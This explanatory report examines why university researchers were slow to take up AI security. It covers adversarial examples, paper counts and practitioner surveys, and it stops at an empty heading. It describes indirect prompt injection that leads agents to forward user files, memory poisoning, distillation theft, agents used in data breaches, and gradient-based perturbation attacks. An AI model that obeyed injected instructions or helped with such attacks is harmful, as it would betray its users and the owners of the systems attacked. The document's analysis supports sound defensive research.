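# Why university researchers were slow to work on AI security, and how institutes linking academia, industry and government try to change that

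## What AI security research is, and what academics are rewarded for

AI security means protecting AI systems from deliberate attack or theft, and protecting people from deliberate misuse of AI. Researchers look for ways someone could fool, copy or exploit an AI system, and for ways to prevent it. Companies, government laboratories and universities all do this research. Critics inside and outside academia have complained for years that universities do too little of it, or work on the wrong parts. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the research involves and what academics gain or lose by doing it.

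An attack on an AI system makes it do something its owner or user did not want. One current example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions such as browsing or sending email. When the agent opens the page, it mistakes the hidden text for a command and, say, forwards the user's files. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this by August 2026. Researchers look for the same kind of weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described how four teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

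A thief could steal a model by breaking into a company's servers and copying the weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. A cheaper method is distillation, in which the copier trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but rivals can distill them too. The targets are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six Chinese companies in their joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses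 against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defences have since cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

An AI system can be misused even if its own security has no flaw. Fadilpašić reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (2026) that a hacker with little skill breached 14 companies by typing vague instructions into Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and leaving the legwork to them. Spain's data protection agency has disclosed the country's first data breach by an AI agent, according to Muncaster's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (2026). Much work on misuse is dual-use research, meaning that its results can help both defenders and attackers. A method that finds software flaws automatically, for example, can help defenders fix those flaws or attackers exploit them.

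### The border with AI safety

AI safety also covers harm that nobody intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation and notices any mismatch. An attacker, Eve, could make the same change on purpose, and the checksum would not reveal it because she can compute a new one to match her version. To detect Eve's change, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

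On this view, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but insecure because a hacker can take it over remotely. A medical system may guard its data well and still be unsafe because its advice is biased. If the hacker crashes the car, the failure is one of both security and safety. Misuse is not consistently classified as either. Lin and colleagues count it as security when someone deliberately exploits a system, and as safety when a patient relies in good faith on a chatbot's wrong medical advice. They point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. That same year, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The labels affect attempts to measure the field, because a search for "AI safety" papers will find some security work and miss the rest.

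### Three research communities

Machine-learning researchers build the models and publish mainly at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A good result there is typically a method that beats earlier ones on a shared test, or a theorem that explains why a method works. The branch that studies attacks on models and defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Not everyone in it is trying to stop real attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists reasons for the work that include defending against a real adversary and measuring progress in machine learning separately from ordinary performance. A researcher with the second motive can do excellent work on an attack that no criminal would use.

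Computer security researchers have their own leading conferences, including the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security. They begin from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sets out the usual levels of attacker knowledge, from a "white-box" attacker, who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, to a "black-box" attacker, who can do little more than send queries and study the replies. Security reviewers most value an attack paper, whose main contribution is a way to break something, when its target is widely used. In a defence paper, the main contribution is a way to protect a system, and that protection has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

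AI systems fit this second community's habits badly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford research centres held in July 2022 for people from industry, universities and government. Developers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but a flaw in a model arises from the interplay of its training data and training algorithm, so fixing it may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its job, or be impossible. It can even be unclear what counts as a flaw. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. Terminology has also taken time to settle. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a taxonomy and glossary, compiled for the US standards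 agency NIST, to give the field a common language.

The security policy community consists of political scientists, lawyers and former officials. They write books, think-tank reports and articles for law reviews and journals such as *International Security*. They look for an explanation that fits the historical record or a recommendation that a ministry could act on, and a new algorithm is of little use to most of their outlets. A careful study of how fraud gangs use chatbots could therefore be hard to publish anywhere, because it may contain no new method for machine-learning reviewers, no way to break a system for security reviewers, and too little about states for policy journals.

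### How an academic career in computing runs

In computing, unlike in most sciences, conferences are at least as prestigious as journals. Researchers submit a full paper by a fixed date, several anonymous peers review it, and the leading conferences reject most submissions. Hiring committees look first for papers at those conferences.

In the United States, which has the best-known tenure system, a university hires a new professor for a trial period of about six years. Senior colleagues then decide whether to grant tenure, a post that normally lasts until retirement, with the help of letters from outside experts in the candidate's field. A professor who is denied tenure usually has to leave. If someone has spent those years working between two research communities, few people in either may be able to vouch for the work.

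Doctoral students do much of the hands-on research. A doctorate takes around five years, and a student who wants an academic job needs several good papers by the end. Supervisors therefore have reason to avoid problems that may yield no publishable results, or results that a company or agency won't let the student publish. Grants pay for the students, their equipment and their computing time. The professor writes a proposal, other academics rank it against others, and the money lasts a few years before the professor must apply again. Musser and colleagues wrote that the incentives of academics, and of industry and government researchers, encourage "a fixation on marginal improvements in summary performance metrics". This was the judgement of a group of experts rather than a measurement, but it fits a system in which reviewers need a quick way to compare hundreds of papers.

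Outsiders who want academics to take up AI security can provide more money, colleagues and access. Targeted funding provides grants only for work on a topic the funder has named. A cross-sector institute brings together university, company and government researchers to work on shared problems, usually with joint money or staff. Under a trusted access programme, an AI company lets vetted users work with models or functions that it withholds from the public. None of these measures directly changes what conference reviewers or tenure committees value.

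### The origin of the complaint

Academic research on adversarial machine learning began with a real opponent, the spammer. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers were doing much the same by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. From 2005 they hid their text inside images. Defenders responded with software that read the text in images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat it. NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop on adversarial machine learning in 2007, but the field stayed small.

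The surge came after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the networks that had just transformed image recognition. They took a picture *x* that a network *f* classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* to the pixels that would produce the wrong answer:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

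The last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values within the permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximation, which worked on every sample they tried. They called inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, small adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise that made the digits barely readable left it at 51 percent. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data, so an attacker might not need to see the target network.

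*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then traced the weakness to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs, which lets many tiny changes accumulate into a big one. The paper also gave a fast method for making adversarial examples, which made the field easier to enter. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on the topic, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list, which selects papers with a classifier trained on the original, had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026. Biggio and Roli had already complained in 2017 that newcomers dated the field to 2014 and were rediscovering what the spam researchers knew.

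Researchers did not rush to study misuse in the same way. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) addressed this gap. Its 26 authors came from universities, non-profit organisations and companies including OpenAI, and the work grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that AI safety research dealt with unintended harm, and that the wider literature on AI and society had paid more attention to problems such as algorithmic bias than to deliberate harm. They considered threats to digital, physical and political security, including automated hacking, drones and propaganda, from technology that existed or was plausible within five years.

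*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers. It said researchers should take dual use seriously, let the risk of misuse influence their choice of problems, and contact the people concerned when they could foresee a harmful application. It also recommended that AI researchers borrow practices from computer security, such as red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker against its own organisation, and that a wider range of experts join the discussion.

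Participants at the workshop described by Brundage and colleagues worried that researchers kept away from the subject because an association with malicious use could tarnish the field, reduce its funding or bring premature regulation. They also worried that policymakers who lacked technical advice could write the rules researchers feared. These concerns came from one meeting and were not backed by a survey. Brundage and colleagues did see "substantial academic incentives" to work on the hardest technical problems, such as adversarial examples. For much of the other work, they called for new incentives and for public and private funding. They also asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings, which would be difficult for academics whose careers depend on publication.

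### Four meanings of "slow"

People who call universities slow on AI security may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can count against another.

They may mean that academics write too few papers. Musser and colleagues cite counts that put adversarial machine learning below 1 percent of academic AI research. But AI research is so large that even a share that small can amount to thousands of papers. Counts of adversarial machine learning also leave out most work on misuse.

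Critics may instead mean that academics work on the wrong problems. The many papers on adversarial examples are evidence against a shortage of research, but they support this second criticism if the attacks in them seldom resemble real ones. Many of these papers assume, for instance, that the attacker can change individual pixels.

How long academics took to start studying a threat after it became visible varied from one threat to the next. They began studying attacks on spam filters after spammers had started carrying them out. But they were early to study attacks on neural networks, since as late as 2023 Musser and colleagues found that such attacks had mostly occurred in research settings.

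The last possibility is that academics produce results nobody uses. Practitioners in one survey knew about adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic", according to *Ares* (2022). Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even the simplest problem, robustness to small changes in an image, remains largely unsolved after a decade of effort, and they argue that the newer problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. If they are right, practitioners have often ignored academic defences because the defences did not work, and better contact with industry would not by itself fix that.

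## How much AI security research universities do

The largest recent counts of papers cover all AI safety research, including security, and most combine university and company papers. They can still show when AI safety research began to grow quickly and roughly how much of it concerns attackers.

### Papers at the machine-learning conferences

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics, such as red-teaming or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). There were 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 percent of the total.

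| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold over these years, so the share of papers is a fairer measure than the number. The share stayed at or below 1 percent until 2022, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and then doubled by 2026. The last row excludes NeurIPS because its 2026 papers came too late to be included. This probably matters little, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

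A bigger worry is that the model was given only titles and abstracts. If researchers began to call familiar kinds of work "safety" once the word became fashionable, some of the growth is relabelling. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports, where much safety research appears.

A second count produced almost the same curve. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, to find out whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. Four of the conferences were on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent) in 2020 to 160 (1.5 percent) in 2023, 580 (4.0 percent) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025.

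Silva filtered the papers in two stages. The first model kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics, and a second read those papers more closely and discarded any in which the concern was a side note. To test the labels, Silva ran samples through a model from a different family, which agreed on 98 percent of papers at the first stage but only 85 percent at the second. A human reviewer looked at 30 first-stage disagreements and found 18 papers that the first model should have dropped and none that it had dropped wrongly.

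The two counts support each other less than their figures suggest, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59 percent of Silva's papers, and both counts relied on DeepSeek models and used nearly the same four classes. Their agreement is good evidence that the rise is real under that definition of safety, but not that the definition is the right one for security.

### How the definition changes the answer

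Suppose that AI security covers only the topics in which someone plays an attacker or tries to stop one. In the three-conference count, the obvious candidates are adversarial robustness (298 papers), red-teaming (286) and safeguards (199). Together they make 783 papers, which is a third of the safety papers but only 1.4 percent of everything the conferences accepted. Widening or narrowing the definition gives quite different answers from the same data:

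| What counts as AI security | Papers | Share of all 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk only | 3 | 0.005% |
| Adversarial robustness only | 298 | 0.5% |
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 1.4% |
| Those three, plus dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | 841 | 1.5% |
| All AI safety | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The figure for adversarial robustness alone is in line with the estimate of under 1 percent that Musser and colleagues cited in 2023. Adding the topics closest to misuse, tests of dangerous capabilities and biorisk, hardly changes the total. The 1.5 percent is rough because some red-teaming papers are about failures that involve no attacker, and because none of the 17 topics is model theft, so a paper on distillation attacks could have been put under almost any of them. In *Whose Safety?*, the same three main topics account for 673 papers, or 1.0 percent of the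 total, and biorisk has one paper.

How image recognition is classified makes a larger difference. Silva counts robustness as safety when the system is a language model or an agent, but as reliability when it is a narrow vision model. A paper on fooling an image classifier therefore doesn't count as safety, while one that uses similar mathematics against a chatbot does. The three-conference count seems to use much the same distinction, since it includes only 105 safety papers of any kind for 2020 to 2022, when researchers were already publishing heavily on adversarial examples.

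That research was never scarce, and the list of such papers that Waseda University took over from Carlini still grows by about 240 a month. If these papers count as AI security, academics took up the subject in large numbers years ago, but research on the security of today's most capable models began in about 2023.

Silva also compared the labels in *Whose Safety?* with those in *Mind the Gap!*, a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller that used a broader definition of safety research. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, Silva's first stage classified only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The two studies covered many of the same conferences, so they disagree mainly because they define safety research differently.

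The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counted more broadly still. Its staff labelled sample articles by hand and used them to develop a classifier, which they ran on all kinds of English-language AI research rather than on a few conferences. Semafor reported that the underlying database held 260 million scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, and that annual output grew by 315 percent. Those articles still made up only 2 percent of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, puts the total at about 45,000 and the share again at about 2 percent, because the rest of AI research was growing too.

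ETO's definition includes adversarial inputs, explainability and bias. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and on using AI to detect crime or intrusions, and the classifier is less likely to pick up policy research. ETO's list of typical topics does not include deliberate misuse. The 2 percent figure therefore overstates the share of security research because it counts so much work on bias and explainability, though it may also miss much of the research on misuse.

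### Papers at the security conferences

The three-conference count and Silva's both leave out the conferences where computer security researchers publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how much they miss. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy into attack papers and defence papers, 1,162 in all after removing duplicates. Of these, 629 had appeared at AI venues, 279 at security venues, and the rest in preprints and elsewhere. A search confined to AI venues would have missed nearly a third of the papers that appeared at one or the other. The true fraction may be lower, because the surveys came from security and privacy conferences and may over-represent work from that community.

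Few of Zhang's papers date from before 2016, but the number per year then grew quickly. It falls after 2022, though Zhang warns against reading this as a real decline, because surveys take time to write and publish and therefore cite little recent work.

Security researchers published few papers on language models at first. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) searched the four main security conferences and four software engineering conferences for 2023 and 2024. A keyword search found more than 1,000 candidates, and after reading them the team kept the 72 that depended on a language model and had to do with security. Judging by the paper's reference list, 38 of these examined the security or safety of the models themselves. Most of the others used language models as tools, for example to find flaws in ordinary software. The machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and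 NeurIPS accepted 471 safety papers in the same two years. The selection rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but machine-learning researchers were clearly publishing far more.

By 2025 the topic had become the largest at one of those security conferences, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that the conference received 1,311 valid submissions, about double the previous year's number, and accepted 211. Security of machine learning, AI and language models was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers, which shows that many researchers were attempting such work.

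For the following year, NDSS (2026) lists 265 accepted papers, and universities produced much of the AI security work among them. NDSS's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026) has several sessions entitled "AI Security", the first of which contains four papers. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Donghua University wrote one, on overloading language-model services by making them "think" endlessly. Teams led by the Technical University of Darmstadt, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Michigan wrote the other three. Of the four papers, only Rensselaer's had company co-authors, from IBM.

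Adding up the papers in such sessions would not give a reliable total. Another "AI Security" session at NDSS included a paper on using machine learning to detect attacks on websites, which is not about the security of AI. A defence against phishing emails written with language models, which is about misuse of AI, appeared under web security. USENIX sorts papers in a similar way in its instructions for authors at its 2027 security conference. A paper that attacks a machine-learning system for spotting phishing sites belongs under web security, and only work on weaknesses specific to machine learning, such as prompt injection, belongs under the security of machine learning.

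### Universities compared with companies

The totals from the machine-learning conferences include work by company researchers, so they are not enough to tell whether universities are lagging. In ETO's counts by organisation for 2019 to 2024, universities are well ahead in volume. Carnegie Mellon contributed to 646 safety articles, Tsinghua to 588, MIT to 452, Stanford to 445 and Berkeley to 412. The most productive company contributed to 363, and the second, Microsoft, to 326. But company papers are cited more. Articles from the leading company averaged about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's.

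Growth also varies by country. Between 2019 and 2024, output grew by 66 percent in the United States, which started from a high base, and by 365 percent in China. So the criticism that universities were slow may be fairer in some countries than in others.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It divided credit for each paper among the institutions involved. Safety and reliability made up 12 percent of the universities' papers and 16 percent of the companies', though the universities published more papers on these topics in total.

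Universities were ahead, however, on what Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These made up 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers. Most of these topics have little to do with security. The closest is misinformation, for which the keyword search also included spam and phishing. It found 53 university papers on this topic and 8 company papers. By this narrow measure, universities published more about misuse than companies did. But the search had no category for hacking or model theft, and companies don't publish everything they find. Strauss and colleagues point to signs that Google DeepMind has been holding research back for competitive reasons.

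### Which complaints the numbers support

The complaint that academics write too few papers on AI security is well founded for language models and other advanced systems from 2019 to 2022, when at most 1 percent of papers at the three machine-learning conferences dealt with any aspect of these systems' safety, including security. The complaint was never true of adversarial examples. Since 2024 it has been hard to defend for attacks on language models, given the growth at the machine-learning conferences and the ranking at NDSS. It may still hold for biological misuse, the subject of three papers in eight years, although specialists may publish such work in biology or policy journals or decide not to publish it.

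Paper counts are weaker evidence on whether academics choose the wrong problems. Silva found that work on attacking and constraining models grew from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, though this group includes alignment training, which is often not designed with an attacker in mind. Fewer than 1 percent of the safety papers drew evidence from systems in use, while 94 percent relied on automated metrics. These figures are consistent with a field somewhat removed from practice, but they do not prove that the attacks were unrealistic, because an abstract seldom shows whether a real attacker could do what the paper assumes.

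The sharpest rise came in 2024, the second year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Part of that delay is the time it takes to do a study and get it through review. Annual totals cannot show how long researchers took to respond to a particular threat, such as prompt injection. Measuring that would require the date the threat appeared and the dates of the first papers on it.

None of these counts measures whether anyone used the results. Citations are the closest substitute. ETO found that AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 were cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But citations come from other researchers, so they don't show whether companies have adopted a defence.

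## Why academics studied attacks that practitioners rarely saw

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns versions of one mathematical problem. The problem grew out of 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. Later researchers instead fixed a limit on the size of the change and asked how often an attacker could cause an error within it. Few criminals have the knowledge of the network that this problem assumes, or would accept its limit on how much they can change the picture.

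### The bounded-perturbation problem

A researcher takes a trained image classifier *f* and a set of test pictures. The attacker receives one picture *x*, whose correct label is *y*, and may add a change *δ* to its pixels. The attacker also knows the model's parameters. The aim is to make the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, as large as possible:

δₘₐₓ = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

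The symbol ‖*δ*‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel, so no pixel may change by more than *ε*. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and *ε* is 0.3, a black pixel can become dark grey but not white. Other versions of the problem limit the number of altered pixels or the total change across the image.

Knowing the parameters lets the attacker compute a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the loss. The attacker nudges every pixel in the harmful direction, pulls back any that has moved by more than *ε*, and computes the gradient again. After a set number of rounds, the researcher checks whether the model now gives a wrong label. Repeating this for all the test pictures gives the model's error rate under attack:

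error rate = average of 1[*f*(*x* + δₘₐₓ) ≠ *y*] over the test pictures

The bracket counts as 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right.

Attacks that make small changes to a picture are a convenient benchmark. A researcher needs only public pictures and a model, not a victim or a company's permission. Because the changes are small, a picture of a 7 should still show a 7, so the researcher can keep the original label and need not pay people to check thousands of altered pictures. The result is a single number, which lets reviewers compare defences. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They traced these rules to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who had meant the problem as a toy that was easy to evaluate and hoped that its solution would carry over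 to harder problems.

The best defences were essentially trained on the benchmark itself and gave little protection against other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. It failed completely when they let the attacker alter the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause an error.

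The benchmark number was also less reliable than it looked. The worst possible change is generally too hard to find exactly, so researchers search for it approximately, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. By 2018 Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown in a series of papers that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported.

### What spammers and fraudsters do instead

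Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to change an input so slightly that people could not tell it from the original, and could not find a compelling example. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. The message has to get past the filter and still deliver an advertisement. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match does start from an original, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and will put up with the result.

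"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examined the examples used to justify research on defences. The most common was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars must plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow down. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can coat the number plate with a spray meant to overexpose the photograph, and forgers were committing cheque fraud without fooling any neural network.

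An attacker can succeed by submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this easier, because they made the model more resistant to small changes but raised its error rate on ordinary pictures.

The criticism came from within the field. Four of the five people who wrote the paper worked at Google Brain, and one, Ian Goodfellow, had helped start the research they were criticising. They said researchers should either study attackers who resemble real ones or justify studying small changes on grounds other than security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, a 2020 paper, likewise found it unclear how the standard rules applied to deployed vision models or to models outside vision.

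Carlini (2021) pressed the point the following year in a talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*. He judged attacks by whether they offered new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. Several of his examples had new ideas but failed one or both of the other tests. Attacks on ad blockers passed all three. The attacker is realistic because a website that earns money from advertising has a motive to fool an ad blocker.

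### What practitioners feared and what they had seen

Some of the earliest systematic evidence from industry comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, a 2020 Microsoft study by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues. They interviewed 28 organisations, speaking at each to a developer of machine-learning models and to someone responsible for security. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware.

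Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones, such as an altered road sign. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so the respondents should have been more alert to such attacks than most of industry.

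These answers describe what people feared, which may have been influenced by the news. The interviewers suspected that poisoning ranked high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), also asked practitioners what they had experienced. Of the 139 who responded, 17 percent said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. When asked for details, most of these described data breaches or ordinary hacking, or gave answers too vague to classify. Only five people, or 3.6 percent of all respondents, described attacks on machine learning.

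Even those five cases may not be examples of the attacks academics study. Two concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another, job applicants gamed a recruitment system by spamming it. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared automation would replace them.

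Respondents may have missed some attacks, because a successful evasion looks like any other model error and fewer than a third said they knew much about adversarial machine learning. Grosse and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts and online groups, so the percentages do not represent industry as a whole. But half the respondents rated their chance of being attacked in the next year as low or very low, which helps explain why few companies were asking universities for help.

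The experts at the July 2022 workshop described by Musser and colleagues took a similar view of the present but were more worried about the future. They knew of some evidence that hackers had exploited weaknesses in deep learning, and they expected more such attacks wherever beating a model would earn a criminal money or give a state a strategic advantage. The resulting report recommended closer collaboration between adversarial machine-learning researchers and cybersecurity practitioners, and government test beds for checking the security of models.

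### Inside two working systems

A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, also in July 2022, produced the best-known statement of the complaint. After a talk on the practitioner survey, several participants from industry remarked that real attackers guess. Some of those present then checked this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples. They then studied two systems in commercial use and one contest. The team included researchers from two universities, Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence.

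One system was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers stop attacks that arrive in bulk, including attempts to learn how a model behaves by sending it many test messages. All the layers mix machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that very little malicious activity gets through all four layers, and only with huge effort. The system's response depends on several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer may not know that a model was involved. Most academic attacks assume that the attacker faces only a model and sees its output.

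The other system was a security company's phishing detector, built on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, it could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and later published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. These pages used easy tricks that had been known for decades, and there was no sign that anyone had used gradients.

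The researchers studied pages that the detector was unsure how to classify, so their evidence would not include a very good adversarial page, which the detector would have misclassified with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that attackers never compute gradients, and called for forensic research that could detect such attacks.

The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector whose workings they could not see. The rules rewarded teams for using few queries. The winners used 320 but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Attack papers usually measure effort by counting queries. By that measure the winners' attack took less effort, but a criminal might prefer to finish sooner.

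Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed papers from the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three papers gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Even basic terms varied in meaning. In some papers a "white-box" attacker had the training data, and in others it did not. The team stressed that each paper's findings were sound individually; the problem was what the papers left out as a group.

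### How much access attackers have

An academic attack can work in practice only if outsiders have the access it assumes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners about such access between April and July 2023. Outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires, in only 4.1 percent of cases. For attacks that do not require seeing inside the model, the share was 34.6 percent.

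The lower figure may understate the danger. Almost half the respondents adapted a model that someone else had built by training it further, and if the original is public, an attacker can practise on it. But this helps the attacker less than full knowledge of the adapted model would. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites an experiment in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time, while attackers with full knowledge always succeeded.

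Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that practitioners allowed:

| Queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-theft papers needing this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
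| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19 percent of practitioners did not answer. Query access tended to be all or nothing, while most papers studied attackers who could make a moderate number of queries. But the mismatch is smaller than it appears in the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a model with no limit. About 24 percent of practitioners allowed 1,000 queries or more, which is enough for most of the evasion attacks.

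Research on poisoning, the attack that companies feared most in 2020, also often assumed that attackers could alter more data than was realistic. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data from public sources as a rough guide to what an outsider could alter, and at most about a tenth of their respondents fell in that range. They concluded that all six of the attacks they examined could happen in practice, but that researchers often overestimated what attackers could do.

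### Whether academics chose badly

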